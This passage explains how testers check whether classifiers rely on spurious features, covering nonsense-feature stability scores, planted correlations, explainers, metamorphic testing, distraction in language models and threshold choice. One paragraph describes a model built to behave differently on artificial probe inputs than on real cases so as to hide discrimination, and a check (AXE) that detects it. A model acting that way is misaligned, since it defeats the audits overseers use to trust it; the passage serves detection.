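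According to Kumar, the network used a general rule about backgrounds for most pictures, which still works on blurred pictures, and memorised the exceptions from fine details, which blurring removes. Unlike adding a nonsense feature, blurring can remove details of the bird that a sound model might need, and the result comes from one training run on one collection. Still, anyone who trusted the stable predictions more than the others would mostly have been relying on predictions based on the background.

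### Training on the test's own nonsense

If developers know that the test adds random web addresses, they can add such addresses to the training messages without changing the labels. Training then pushes the model to ignore web addresses, and its score rises towards 1. Nothing in this training discourages the model from using message headers, which are as helpful as before.

The improvement is real for web addresses, and training on altered inputs can have wider benefits. A diagnostic model trained on both real chest X-rays and ones modified by the program *RoentMod* was generally more accurate than a similar model trained only on real ones. But once a model has trained on one kind of alteration, its score on that kind is weak evidence about how it treats other irrelevant material. The tester should use a different kind of nonsense, preferably one chosen after training has finished.

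A dishonest developer could even build a model that behaves differently on altered inputs. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) discuss a model that discriminates on real cases but not on the artificial ones that explainers use to probe it. Their check, AXE, uses only real cases. It takes the features that an explanation lists as important and tries to predict the model's output for each case from other cases that are similar in those features. If the explanation has left out the feature the model uses, the predictions tend to be poor. They report that AXE detected every such deception in their experiments. AXE tests explanations rather than models, but a stability tester can apply the same principle by keeping altered inputs as close as possible to real ones.

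### What a planted correlation tests

To test with a misleading mark, as with nonsense columns in a table, the tester has to add the mark and then train a new model. The result therefore describes the training procedure and can't show whether a hospital's existing classifier uses such marks.

If the new model uses the planted mark, the hospital learns that its procedure can pick up a mark of that strength. This is a good reason to look for real marks in the original data, but not evidence that it contained any.

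Planting a feature doesn't guarantee that the new model will use it, either. Zhou and colleagues re-examined an earlier experiment in which the background perfectly predicted whether a picture showed a dog or a bird. They found that a model trained on those pictures could reach high accuracy using the animal alone, the background alone or both. To remove this ambiguity, they assigned labels at random and added a feature, such as a watermark, only to the pictures labelled "positive". No classifier can be expected to beat 50% on new pictures of this kind without using the watermark, so one that reaches 95% must be using it. Researchers then know that the model relies on the watermark, but the model is even less like one that anybody would deploy.

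Planted features in many studies are also unrealistically strong. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) criticizes studies of planted features in text for covering only extreme cases. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trained image classifiers with a planted feature at eleven rates, from 0% to 100%. As the rate rose, the classifiers relied more on the planted feature, and the explainer used in the paper gave less weight to the real content of the images. The correlation between the two trends was 0.85 on one collection and 0.82 on the other.

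### Whether explanations find the planted feature

Testers can vary a feature only if they suspect it, and they usually get their suspicions from explainers. Zhou and colleagues used their method to check whether explainers are reliable enough for this. They trained 100 networks to tell similar bird species apart, using images with random labels and one of five planted changes: a watermark, blur, noise, or a shift in brightness or hue. About 70 networks exceeded 95% accuracy. Explanations for these networks should have put nearly all their weight on the altered region.

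None of the five explainers did this consistently. The best, SHAP, put 69% of the weight on regions that covered an average of 40% of the image. A random explanation would have put 40% there. SHAP was often better at detecting a watermark that was present than at showing that a missing watermark had decided the label.

The team ran a similar test on beer reviews with random labels. They changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A network learned to predict the labels with over 97% accuracy. Attention weights control how much each word contributes to the network's summary of the text, and researchers sometimes interpret them as an explanation. The articles made up 7.9% of the text and received only 8.6% of the attention. Models designed to select a few words first and classify from those alone were much better at picking out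 the articles, though they sometimes selected decoy articles unrelated to the label.

Adebayo and colleagues asked what happens when the user doesn't know which feature to look for. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, and used the spurious score to confirm which models used the planted feature. When the user knew about the tag and looked at tagged images, explainers that highlight pixels usually highlighted it. But they also tended to highlight the tag for normal models, which did not use it. All the explainers performed poorly on the blur.

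They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible spurious features. The table gives the median answers for models that relied on a spurious feature.

| Explanation shown | Without a warning | With a warning |
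|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Highlighted pixels (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people more cautious, but only those who received both the warning and TCAV rejected the unsound models. TCAV requires someone to name the concept in advance, so even this success depended on knowing what to look for. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general verdict, arguing that some explainers may detect unknown spurious correlations. It measures how much explanations of spurious and normal models differ, which is an easier test than having a person notice the fault with only one model to examine.

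An explanation also can't establish that a model ignores a feature. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, for a broad class of explainers, a feature can receive zero weight even though changing it would change the model's output. Explanations can suggest which features to vary, but the tester still has to vary them to see whether the output changes.

### Searching for features nobody listed

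Recent work tries to automate the search. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, had a language model read training texts without their labels and propose superficial patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. Their system then filters and tests the patterns:

1. Keep the patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another.
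2. Check whether the classifier predicts that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
3. Edit the pattern out of individual texts while preserving their meaning.
4. Measure how far the classifier's probability for the label falls.

On MNLI, a dataset with the same task as SNLI, the search produced ten patterns. The last step confirmed that BERT used nine and RoBERTa six, although both had trained on the same data. One pattern was "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It multiplied the odds of the "contradicts" label by ten, yet neither model measurably relied on it. A strong correlation in the data therefore does not establish that a model relies on the pattern, and a result for one model may not hold for another.

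The same search on film reviews found ten words in each of two datasets. Thirteen of these occurred often enough to test, and the tests found no reliance on any of them. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because the task is about sentiment words. The classifier may still use such words. The edits had to preserve the sentiment, so other words presumably continued to express it, as in a removal test with redundant features.

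The final step also has weaknesses. The researchers audited 100 edited texts and found that 6 had not kept their correct label. When several patterns occurred together, the system removed them all at once, so the measured fall in probability is an upper limit on what any one of them contributed.

For images, Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy, which groups explanations of many predictions to reveal a model's distinct strategies. It struggled with complex features and very small groups of exceptions. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks and tests statistically whether each block's importance differs between models, so nobody has to name a feature first. *CB-SLICE* (2026) searches the model's errors for groups with a common cause. It needs labelled data containing some of those errors, and those errors may not appear if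 every example comes from the training hospital.

*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) describes a method for classifiers that use both images and text, which flags predictions that depend unusually heavily on one of the two. The method flagged every prediction driven by a planted image feature and 73.8% of those driven by planted text, with no false alarms. A looser threshold caught 81.0% of the text-driven predictions but also flagged 4.4% of normal inputs in one dataset and 6.7% in the other. The evaluation used at most 15 inputs per group, and the method needs a set of reference predictions to define what is usual. If most of those predictions already depend on the misleading feature, relying on it will not look unusual.

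A search that finds no misleading patterns is as hard to interpret as a perfect stability score. Ravuru and Srivastava's system tested 95 candidate patterns on one set of human preference data and kept none. They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the data had no misleading patterns or had only ones that their short programs could not express, such as a topic or writing style.

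## What a changed prediction shows

When a tester adds a random web address to a message and the label flips from "not spam" to "spam", the filter is sensitive to this change to the message. One flip is enough to prove this if the filter always gives the same label to the same input, but it does not prove that the filter relies on a spurious feature in ordinary use. The original message contained no such address, and the flip may be due to the message's new length, its strangeness or, in some designs, the tester having trained a new model. Some additions also turn out to carry real information about the label. The tester needs a separate control for each of these possible causes.

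### Retraining changes the model

A tester who adds nonsense columns to tabular data before training gets a new model, and the columns may not be the reason its labels differ from the old model's. Many learning algorithms use random numbers. A neural network starts from random weights, for example, and a random forest draws random examples and columns for each tree. Changing the *seed*, the number that starts the random sequence, produces a different model from the same data, and the two models will disagree about some inputs. Keeping the seed fixed doesn't solve this, because an algorithm with more columns uses the random numbers differently.

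As a control, a tester can measure how often models disagree when only the seed differs. Suppose the tester trains five models without the nonsense columns and five with them. That gives 10 pairs of models without the columns and 25 mixed pairs. If the labels differ on an average of 6% of inputs in the pairs without the columns and 7% in the mixed pairs, the columns account for only about one percentage point of the disagreement. The 25 mixed pairs reuse the same ten models, so they provide much less information than 25 independent comparisons.

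Redrawing the values in the retrained model's nonsense columns avoids the problem, because both labels then come from the same model. If the label changes, the retrained model must rely on those columns.

The number of nonsense columns also affects the result. At each branch of a tree, a random forest usually considers a random selection of columns, often about the square root of the total. With 20 real columns and 100 nonsense ones, it considers 10 of the 120. In about 15% of cases all ten are nonsense, so the tree has to branch on noise. With ten nonsense columns instead of 100, this happens in about 0.2% of cases. A forest may therefore rely on random numbers mainly because the tester added so many.

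### Dilution in distance-based methods

Adding nonsense features can change a nearest-neighbours classifier's prediction even if the classifier has learned nothing from them, because the standard version gives every feature equal weight when measuring how close an input is to each training example.

Suppose an input's nearest neighbour, A, has the label "pneumonia" and lies at a squared distance of 4. The next nearest, B, has the label "healthy" and lies at a squared distance of 5. The tester adds ten columns of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the new values are *t*ⱼ for the input, *a*ⱼ for A and *b*ⱼ for B, the columns change the difference between the two squared distances by

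*D* = Σ(*a*ⱼ − *t*ⱼ)² − Σ(*b*ⱼ − *t*ⱼ)² = Σ[(*a*ⱼ² − *b*ⱼ²) − 2*t*ⱼ(*a*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ)]

where the sums run over the ten columns. In each column, the term *a*ⱼ² − *b*ⱼ² has a variance of 4 and the term 2*t*ⱼ(*a*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ) has a variance of 8. The two terms are uncorrelated, so the variance of *D* is 12 per column, or 120 in all, and its standard deviation is about 11.

A stays closer than B only if *D* is less than 1, the original gap. With a standard deviation of 11, the chance of that is about 54%. Even a single random column would reverse the order about 28% of the time.

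This classifier does rely on the nonsense columns under the definition of reliance, because changing them changes its output. But it would treat any ten columns on that scale the same way, so the changed prediction is not evidence that training pushed it towards misleading features, which is what happened with the newsgroup classifier and the headers.

To check for dilution, the tester can multiply the nonsense columns by 0.1. They still contain the same information, but their squared differences are 100 times smaller. The standard deviation of *D* falls to 0.11, and A almost always stays closer. Rescaling would not affect an ordinary decision tree, because it can use a cut-off ten times smaller. If rescaling removes most of the flips, the size of the nonsense values was causing them.

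Dilution is still a weakness, because a hospital that feeds dozens of irrelevant measurements into a nearest-neighbours classifier will get worse predictions. The remedy is to remove or down-weight those columns, but that would not help with a scanner mark.

### The rule about uninformative attributes

Before LIME existed, software engineers had a version of the nonsense-feature test called *metamorphic testing*, which they developed for programs whose correct output nobody knows in advance. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then checks for that effect. For example, without knowing the standard deviation of a list of numbers, a tester can check that a program calculating it gives the same result when the list is reordered and twice the result when every number is doubled.

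*Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing* (Xie, Ho and colleagues, 2010) contains eleven such rules for classifiers. One concerns an *uninformative attribute*, a feature that is equally associated with every class. If a tester adds such a feature to the training data and the test case, then retrains the classifier, the predicted class should stay the same.

They also worked out which rules are *necessary properties* of nearest neighbours and naive Bayes, meaning that any correct implementation of the algorithm must obey them. Nearest neighbours takes a vote among the *k* closest examples. Naive Bayes multiplies the probabilities of the feature values within each class, as if the features were independent.

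| Change that should leave the prediction alone | Necessary for nearest neighbours | Necessary for naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale and shift the feature values | Yes | Yes |
| Swap the names of the classes (the prediction should change name accordingly) | No | Yes |
| Reorder the features | Yes | Yes |
| Add an uninformative attribute | Yes | Yes |
| Add an attribute strongly associated with the predicted class | No | Yes |
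| Add the test case, with its predicted label, to the training data | Yes | No |
| Duplicate the training examples of the predicted class | Yes | Yes |
| Duplicate the examples of other classes under new class names | No | Yes |
| Give some examples of other classes new class names | Yes | No |
| Remove another class entirely | No | Yes |
| Remove some examples of other classes | No | No |

The "No" entries for nearest neighbours arise mostly because a change can bring different examples into the vote. If the predicted class won with only two votes out of five, removing another class brings in new neighbours, which may all vote for a third class. When *k* is 1, all eleven rules become necessary.

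The dilution example seems to contradict the fourth row because the rule is broader than its proof. Xie and colleagues prove the rule only for an attribute that has the same value, *a*, in every training example and in the test case. Such an attribute adds (*a* − *a*)² = 0 to every distance, so the order of the neighbours can't change. In naive Bayes it multiplies every class's score by the same amount.

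A correct nearest-neighbour program can change its prediction when the added attribute is equally associated with every class but is not constant. Suppose that half the examples in each class have the value 0 and half have the value 1, and that the test case has 0. Before the attribute is added, the nearest neighbour is at a squared distance of 1, and an example of another class is at 1.5. If the nearest neighbour has the value 1 and the other example has 0, adding the attribute makes the squared distances 2 and 1.5, and the prediction changes when *k* = 1.

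Random columns can also change the output of a correct naive Bayes program. With 100 training examples in each of two classes, a random column might by chance average 0.1 in the first class and −0.1 in the second. If the column's standard deviation is 1 in both classes, a value of 2 in that column multiplies a test case's odds of being in the first class by e^0.4, or about 1.5. The model has learned an accidental pattern from the nonsense, and that pattern would shrink with more data.

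A constant column is a useful control for these two algorithms. If adding one changes the predictions, the program is faulty, but if only random columns change them, the program may be working as intended.

### Bugs and unmet expectations

Xie and colleagues applied the rules to Weka, a widely used open-source machine-learning package. They generated small random datasets with four features and three classes. Weka's nearest-neighbours program broke none of the necessary rules but broke some of the others. For instance, when three neighbours had three different labels, it predicted whichever label came first in its list, so swapping the names of the classes could change the prediction.

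That is not a bug, because a program that has to return one label must break ties somehow, and the algorithm doesn't specify how. But a scientist who assumed that the order of the labels didn't matter would be wrong about this program. Xie and colleagues therefore distinguish a *defect*, where the program violates a necessary property of its algorithm, from behavior that users don't expect.

Weka's naive Bayes program broke necessary rules, including the one about uninformative attributes. Xie and colleagues trace that violation to the way the program estimates how common each class is. It adds one to every count (Laplace smoothing) so that no class has a probability of zero. In their example, eight training examples belong to four of six possible classes. Each of the two empty classes should have a probability of zero but gets 1/14, or about 7%. The program sometimes predicted a class it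 had seen no examples of. A new column can affect such a class differently from the others, presumably because the program has no examples to estimate the column's values from.

Whether this is a bug depends on what the program is supposed to do. Xie and colleagues consider it a defect and recommend making the smoothing optional. Someone who considers the smoothing part of the algorithm could reply that the program follows its specification and that the smoothed version doesn't have to satisfy the rule.

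Adding an uninformative attribute can reveal faults that are hard to notice from accuracy alone. To measure how well the rules detect bugs, Xie and colleagues inserted small errors into Weka's code. One error made the nearest-neighbours program overwrite its running total of squared differences instead of adding to it. On data with a strong signal, the faulty program was wrong only 1.55% of the time, which few developers would find suspicious. Adding an uninformative attribute changed its prediction in 27% of the test pairs. But the same rule missed many other errors. Of the faulty versions that the tests could in principle have detected, it caught 6 of 21 for nearest neighbours and 12 of 22 for naive Bayes, while all the rules together caught 19 and 20 respectively.

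Nobody has a comparable list of necessary properties for a large neural network. BERT's design, for example, does not guarantee that its prediction will stay the same when a random Twitter handle is added to the input. A changed prediction therefore means that the model did not behave as the tester expected, and how serious that is depends on how reasonable the expectation was.

### Length, position and unfamiliar material

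Adding text to an input also makes it longer, moves the existing words and may push some of them past the model's length limit. Suppose a model accepts 512 fragments of text and a post has 500. If the tester adds 30 fragments at the start, the software cuts the last 18 fragments of the post. If those contained the sentence that decided the label, a changed prediction shows only that the model relied on that sentence.

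The remedy is to compare the nonsense with a neutral addition of the same length in the same place. For e-mail, this could be a routine line such as "Sent from my phone", repeated or trimmed to fit, if that line is equally common in both classes. The tester should measure length in the fragments the model splits text into, because a random handle usually splits into more fragments than an ordinary word with the same number of letters.

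Suppose 95 of 1,000 messages flip after the random address and 80 flip after the neutral line. The address seems to account for at most 15 of the flips. The tester can learn more by comparing the results message by message. If 70 messages flip both times, then 25 flip only with the address and 10 flip only with the neutral line. If the two additions were equally disruptive, the difference between these two counts would have a standard error of about √35, or 5.9. The observed difference of 15 is about 2.5 times that, so the address probably has some effect beyond its length.

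The remaining effect may still be due to unfamiliarity, because a model that was never trained on random strings may respond to them unpredictably without having learned to connect them with any label. The tester can check this by using a real address from ordinary mail with the same number of fragments as the random one. If the real address changes few predictions, the unfamiliar characters are a more likely cause than the presence of an address.

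### What CheckList compared

CheckList, the 2020 toolkit behind the tweet experiment, applied metamorphic testing, an idea from software engineering, to language. In an *invariance test*, the tester edits the input in a way that should not affect the correct label and counts the predictions that change. Adding the random web addresses and handles was one such test. The table gives the percentage of predictions that Ribeiro and colleagues counted as failures in five of these tests, all on tweets about airlines.

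| Change to the tweet | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a random address or handle | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Replace a neutral word with another | 9.4 | 16.2 | 12.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Change a place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Change a person's name | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |

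The other rows provide a rough control for the first. Amazon's service failed much more often with random web addresses and handles than with any other change, so those additions seem to have affected it in particular. Google's service failed more often when a place name changed than with random addresses and handles, and its failure rate was above 10% in every row. Its 13.4% in the first row may therefore reflect general instability more than a special problem with web addresses.

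Another test gives some support for this reading. Ribeiro and colleagues added plainly negative phrases such as "You are lame." to tweets and counted a failure if the predicted sentiment became noticeably more positive. Google's service failed on 34.6% of the tweets, so it was probably responding to something other than the meaning of the added words.

BERT and RoBERTa had learned the task from film reviews, so unfamiliarity may explain some of their failures, but it explains those of the commercial services less well. CheckList did not test a neutral addition of equal length, so the effect of random characters can't be separated from the effect of a longer tweet in these figures.

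The team also tested a version of BERT that answers questions about a short passage. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the passage caused failures in 9.8% of cases, compared with 11.6% for swapping two letters in the question.

### Cats and mathematics problems

Most of the 2025 and 2026 work on irrelevant text concerns question answering. The best-known example is a sentence about cats from *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, in which Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for short additions that make language models fail at mathematics problems. One language model proposed changes to a problem, a second tried to solve the changed problem, and a third judged whether the answer was wrong, for up to 20 rounds per problem.

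The search found changes that made the second model, DeepSeek V3, fail on 574 of 1,618 problems it had originally solved. DeepSeek R1, a stronger model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, also failed on 114 of these changed problems. The researchers read the changed problems and found that only about 60% still had their original meaning. For the others, a different answer might have been correct. Anyone who uses a program to generate additions needs a similar check before counting changed predictions.

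The researchers took three sentences from the successful changes, each of which could follow any problem: advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" They added each one to 225 new problems and compared the error rates with those from repeated runs on the unaltered problems.

| Addition | Error rate of R1, relative to chance | Error rate of a smaller model trained on R1's output |
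|---|---|---|
| Advice about saving | 1.7 times | 1.94 times |
| Fact about cats | 1.0 times | 1.24 times |
| Suggested answer | 2.0 times | 1.24 times |
| Any of the three | 3.0 times | 2.83 times |

Rajeev and colleagues claim in their paper's summary that the sentence about cats more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. Their detailed results do not support this for either model, and they show no increase for R1. They published these figures in March 2025 and revised the paper that July.

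The 1.5% chance baseline in the last row of the table is probably too low. R1's error rate was 4.5% when any of the three sentences could cause the error, but three sentences give a model three opportunities to fail. If each had a 1.5% chance of coinciding with a random error, and those errors were independent, at least one would do so 4.4% of the time. Random errors tend to recur on the same hard problems, so the proper baseline is probably between 1.5% and 4.4%. The sample is also small, and 4.5% of 225 problems is only about ten errors.

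The suggested answer makes a claim about the solution, so it is not a nonsense feature. In one example, R1 gave a triangle's side length as 61. With the suggested answer added, its written solution mentioned the suggestion and gave 175. The wrong answer came from the content of the added sentence, and a random string of the same length would not have produced it.

The additions also made some responses longer. For 28% of the altered problems, R1's response was more than one and a half times as long as before. Some of this may be chance, because response length varies between runs, but a score based only on the final answer would not reflect the change.

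### Flat accuracy and unstable answers

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, used additions much closer to nonsense features. They strung random letters into pseudo-words and put about 10,000 fragments of this text before each question. They tested eight language models on four sets of questions. Two sets were multiple choice, which resembles classification because the model picks one of a few options. The other two required an answer in the model's own words.

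The models' answers vary from run to run, which is a serious problem for this design. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran each question 20 times without nonsense and 20 times with it, using ten different pieces of nonsense twice each. Even so, if a model answers a question correctly half the time, the two success rates will typically differ by about 16 percentage points by chance alone. To estimate how much difference would appear if the nonsense had no effect, they repeatedly drew imaginary "before" and "after" groups from the runs without nonsense. They then subtracted this estimate, the *noise floor*, from their results.

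Their measure of instability is the average of |Δᵢ| over all the questions, where Δᵢ is the change in the success rate on question *i*. They also report the average drop among the 10% of questions with the largest drops. The table gives the results, in percentage points, for five of the models on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Accuracy without nonsense | Change in accuracy | Instability | Fall in the worst tenth |
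|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

A changed prediction can correct a mistake as well as introduce one. In the clearest case, GPT-4.1's success rate fell by almost 20 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions, but gains on other questions kept its overall accuracy unchanged. On another multiple-choice set, random letters raised the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by 8.5 points.

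*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (2025) put shuffled passages from *Moby-Dick* and *Frankenstein* before questions and found that the accuracy of most models stayed almost flat. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy dropped by about 10%, though its results varied so much that the drop may not be reliable. The flat averages are evidence that irrelevant prose did little overall harm to the other models, but they don't establish that individual answers stayed the same.

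The instability that Zhang and colleagues measured is related to the prediction-stability score but isn't its opposite. Measuring instability requires the correct answers and ignores a change from one wrong answer to another. It also averages over the ten pieces of nonsense first, so a piece that helps on a question can cancel out one that hurts.

Different models were unstable on different questions. The correlation between two models' changes on the same questions averaged 0.00 on MMLU-Pro. Predictions were no more likely to change on ambiguous questions than on clear ones, but they tended to change more when the model was already uncertain, with a modest correlation of 0.21. This fits the earlier point about inputs near a decision boundary. Testers who compare the flip rates of two kinds of input should therefore match the inputs by how certain the model was before the features were added.

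### Distraction or learned reliance

A model is *distracted* if irrelevant material, whatever its content, weakens its use of the relevant material. It has a *learned reliance* on a feature if it learned in training to associate that feature with particular answers, as the newsgroup classifier associated "Posting" with atheism. Both problems can cause the same change in prediction, but they need different remedies, and the nonsense-feature test is meant to reveal only learned reliance.

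The direction of the flips can help show whether the model treats an addition as evidence or is distracted by it. If the model treats a web address as evidence of spam, nearly all the flips should be from "not spam" to "spam". Distraction might cause flips in both directions, as in the experiments with pseudo-words. But a distracted model may fall back on a default answer, so its flips could also go mostly one way. A tester can look for such a default by giving the model the addition without a message.

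*When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) found that irrelevant text can shift predictions toward one label. It tested models on questions about images, a task close to classification with "yes" and "no" as the labels. Adding text unrelated to the image generally lowered accuracy, and in most settings the models answered "yes" less often. The effect was usually larger when the prompt presented the same text as possibly related to the image. The text's length can't explain that difference. The models were responding partly to the suggestion that the text mattered, which is reasonable.

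The best evidence for distraction comes from inside the models. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied five openly available language models, each with at most about eight billion parameters. They measured how a sentence placed before an incomplete statement changes the model's *logit* for the correct next word. The logit is the score from which the model calculates the word's probability. Their running example is "The capital of Germany is", and the correct next word is "Berlin".

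| Text placed before the statement | Change in the logit for "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| A longer sentence about computers | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

If the other scores stay the same, a fall of 1.1 cuts the odds of "Berlin" against any other word to about a third of what they were, and a fall of 2.3 cuts them to about a tenth. The longer sentence about computers therefore lowered the odds almost as much as a false statement about the capital.

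Kukreja and colleagues traced part of the loss to a few *attention heads*, the components that determine which earlier words influence the next one. These heads drew mainly on the question when the irrelevant sentence was absent, but adding it shifted some of their attention to the irrelevant words. They then gave more support to computer-related words and less to the right answer, "Berlin", mostly because the question contributed less. The irrelevant words did not directly suppress "Berlin".

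The researchers next blocked about ten of these heads, roughly 1% of the total, from using the irrelevant text. They chose the heads using a test of factual recall and kept the same set for four other tasks. On average, this recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to the irrelevant text, while largely preserving the benefit of useful text. A reliance learned for one task probably wouldn't depend on the same few heads in every task. The result therefore suggests that distraction is a major cause of the loss in these models, but it leaves 43% of the loss unexplained. It also doesn't show that the much larger models in the pseudo-word experiments fail in the same way.

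The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because a language model also learns a general tendency to use everything in its input, even though that tendency isn't tied to any one feature. In ordinary writing, earlier text is usually relevant to what comes next, so training rewards the model for using it.

Training can weaken this habit. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a language model, describes a test in which the model answered factual questions with and without documents that lacked the answer. The documents reduced its scores by 30–40%. After training on questions with irrelevant context, the drop was 10%. The test prompt began with four worked examples whose documents did support their answers, which gave some reason to expect the same of the final question. The improvement shows that the sensitivity depends on training, but training would probably have helped whether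 the original problem was distraction or a learned expectation that documents contain answers.

Rajeev and colleagues' experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations either, because they compare error rates without examining what the models had learned. Since the pseudo-words were random strings, the models are unlikely to have learned to rely on any particular one. The lack of agreement between models also makes it unlikely that they all learned the same misleading pattern from similar data. But each model could still have learned its own response to strange text.

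A more direct test would train two copies of a classifier on the same messages, with random web addresses added mostly to spam for one copy and equally often to both classes for the other. The number of addresses and the length of the messages would be the same for both. If adding a new random address changed both copies' predictions equally often, distraction would be the more likely cause. If it changed the first copy's predictions more often, and mostly to "spam", then after accounting for differences between random seeds, the extra changes would be due to the link that copy had learned between addresses and spam.

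## Using the score to decide whether to trust a model

Someone deciding whether to deploy a model can use the nonsense-feature test as a diagnostic test. They set a threshold and *flag* every model whose prediction-stability score falls below it. How reliable the result is depends on two rates. The *detection rate* is the share of models flagged among those that rely on a spurious feature, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share flagged among all other models.

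### What a pass and a flag are worth

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 30% of candidate models rely on a spurious feature, and that the test flags 40% of those and 10% of the others. For 1,000 models, the numbers are:

| | Rely on a spurious feature | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 70 | 190 |
| Passed | 180 | 630 | 810 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

A flag raises the probability that a model relies on a spurious feature from 30% to 120/190, or about 63%. A pass lowers it only to 180/810, so about 22% of the models deployed after passing would still rely on a spurious feature.

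Each result multiplies the odds that a model is bad by a fixed ratio. The ratio is 0.40/0.10, or 4, for a flag and 0.60/0.90, or two-thirds, for a pass. If only 5% of candidates were bad, a flag would raise the probability that a model is bad to about 17%, so most flagged models would be sound.

The real ratios could be worse than these. A model that relies on a strong shortcut, such as the newsgroup headers, might be less affected by random features than a sound model that combines many weak clues. If the test flagged 5% of the bad models and 10% of the sound ones, a pass would raise the probability that a model is bad from 30% to 31%, and a flag would lower it to 18%.

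### Whether anyone has measured the rates

No published study seems to have measured either rate for the nonsense-feature test on real models. To measure them, researchers would first have to establish by other means which models rely on a spurious feature. Adebayo and colleagues used their spurious score to do this for models with planted features. A researcher could train a few hundred such models and run the nonsense-feature test on each. The measured rates would probably be better than those in practice, because Adebayo's definitions leave out models that rely moderately on the feature, which are the hardest to classify.

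The closest measurement, from *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues, 2025), is for a different test. The researchers trained neural networks on time series, such as the acceleration of a walking robot. They added a spike to the start of every training example in one class and left the test data unchanged. On one dataset, this cut test accuracy from 90% to 49%. Their test calculates how strongly the model's error responds to each point in the series, averaged over a class, and flags the model if a single point accounts for more than 15% of the total response.

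The test flagged 19 of 24 networks trained with the spike and none of 24 trained without it, for a detection rate of 79% and a false-alarm rate of zero. Because the samples are small, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 60% to 91%, and the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 12%. The researchers also used only the 24 of 40 datasets on which the spike had clearly harmed the network. The spike matched the label perfectly in training, which made it more obvious than most real spurious features.

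Their threshold of 15% is just above 14.6%, the highest value for any network trained without the spike. According to their published scores, a threshold of 10% would have caught 22 of the 24 bad networks but also flagged two of the others. The same trade-off applies to a threshold on *S*, the stability score.

### Choosing a threshold

If rejecting a sound model causes a loss of 1 and deploying a model that relies on a spurious feature causes a loss of *L*, deploying is the better choice when *L* times the odds of a bad model is less than 1. In the first example, those odds are 3:7 before the test, 2:7 after a pass and 12:7 after a flag. Deploying a model that passed makes sense only if *L* is below 3.5, and rejecting a flagged model makes sense only if *L* is above about 0.58. Outside that range, the result doesn't change the decision, so there is no reason to run the test.

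The next table, which also uses invented numbers, adds a more lenient and a stricter threshold for the same 1,000 models. Its last three columns give the total cost of the mistakes.

| Flag if *S* is below | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Cost if *L* = 1 | Cost if *L* = 2 | Cost if *L* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 25% | 2% | 239 | 464 | 914 |
| 0.95 | 40% | 10% | 250 | 430 | 790 |
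| 0.99 | 70% | 40% | 370 | 460 | 640 |

The best threshold is 0.90 when *L* is 1, 0.95 when it is 2 and 0.99 when it is 4. If *L* is 10, as it might be for a diagnostic model, even the strictest threshold gives a total loss of 1,180, compared with 700 for rejecting all 1,000 models. A rule such as "trust any model that scores above 0.95" therefore can't be justified without estimates of the two rates, the share of bad candidates and the losses from wrong decisions.

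### A score based on nearby training examples

Several other measures are called trust scores or judge whether a prediction is trustworthy. They use different information and detect different faults.

| Measure | What goes in | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction stability | Inputs without labels, and added nonsense | Sensitivity to the added material |
| Nearest-neighbour trust score | An input, labelled training examples and a measure of distance | A prediction that conflicts with the labels of similar examples |
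| Word-relatedness check | A correct prediction, an explainer's list of words and the name of the class | Apparent reliance on words unrelated to the class |
| Audit composite | Explanations before and after noise, and the model's output with features masked | Explanations that change under noise |
| Clinical composite | The model's confidence, a written explanation and guideline statements | Mostly predictions with low confidence |

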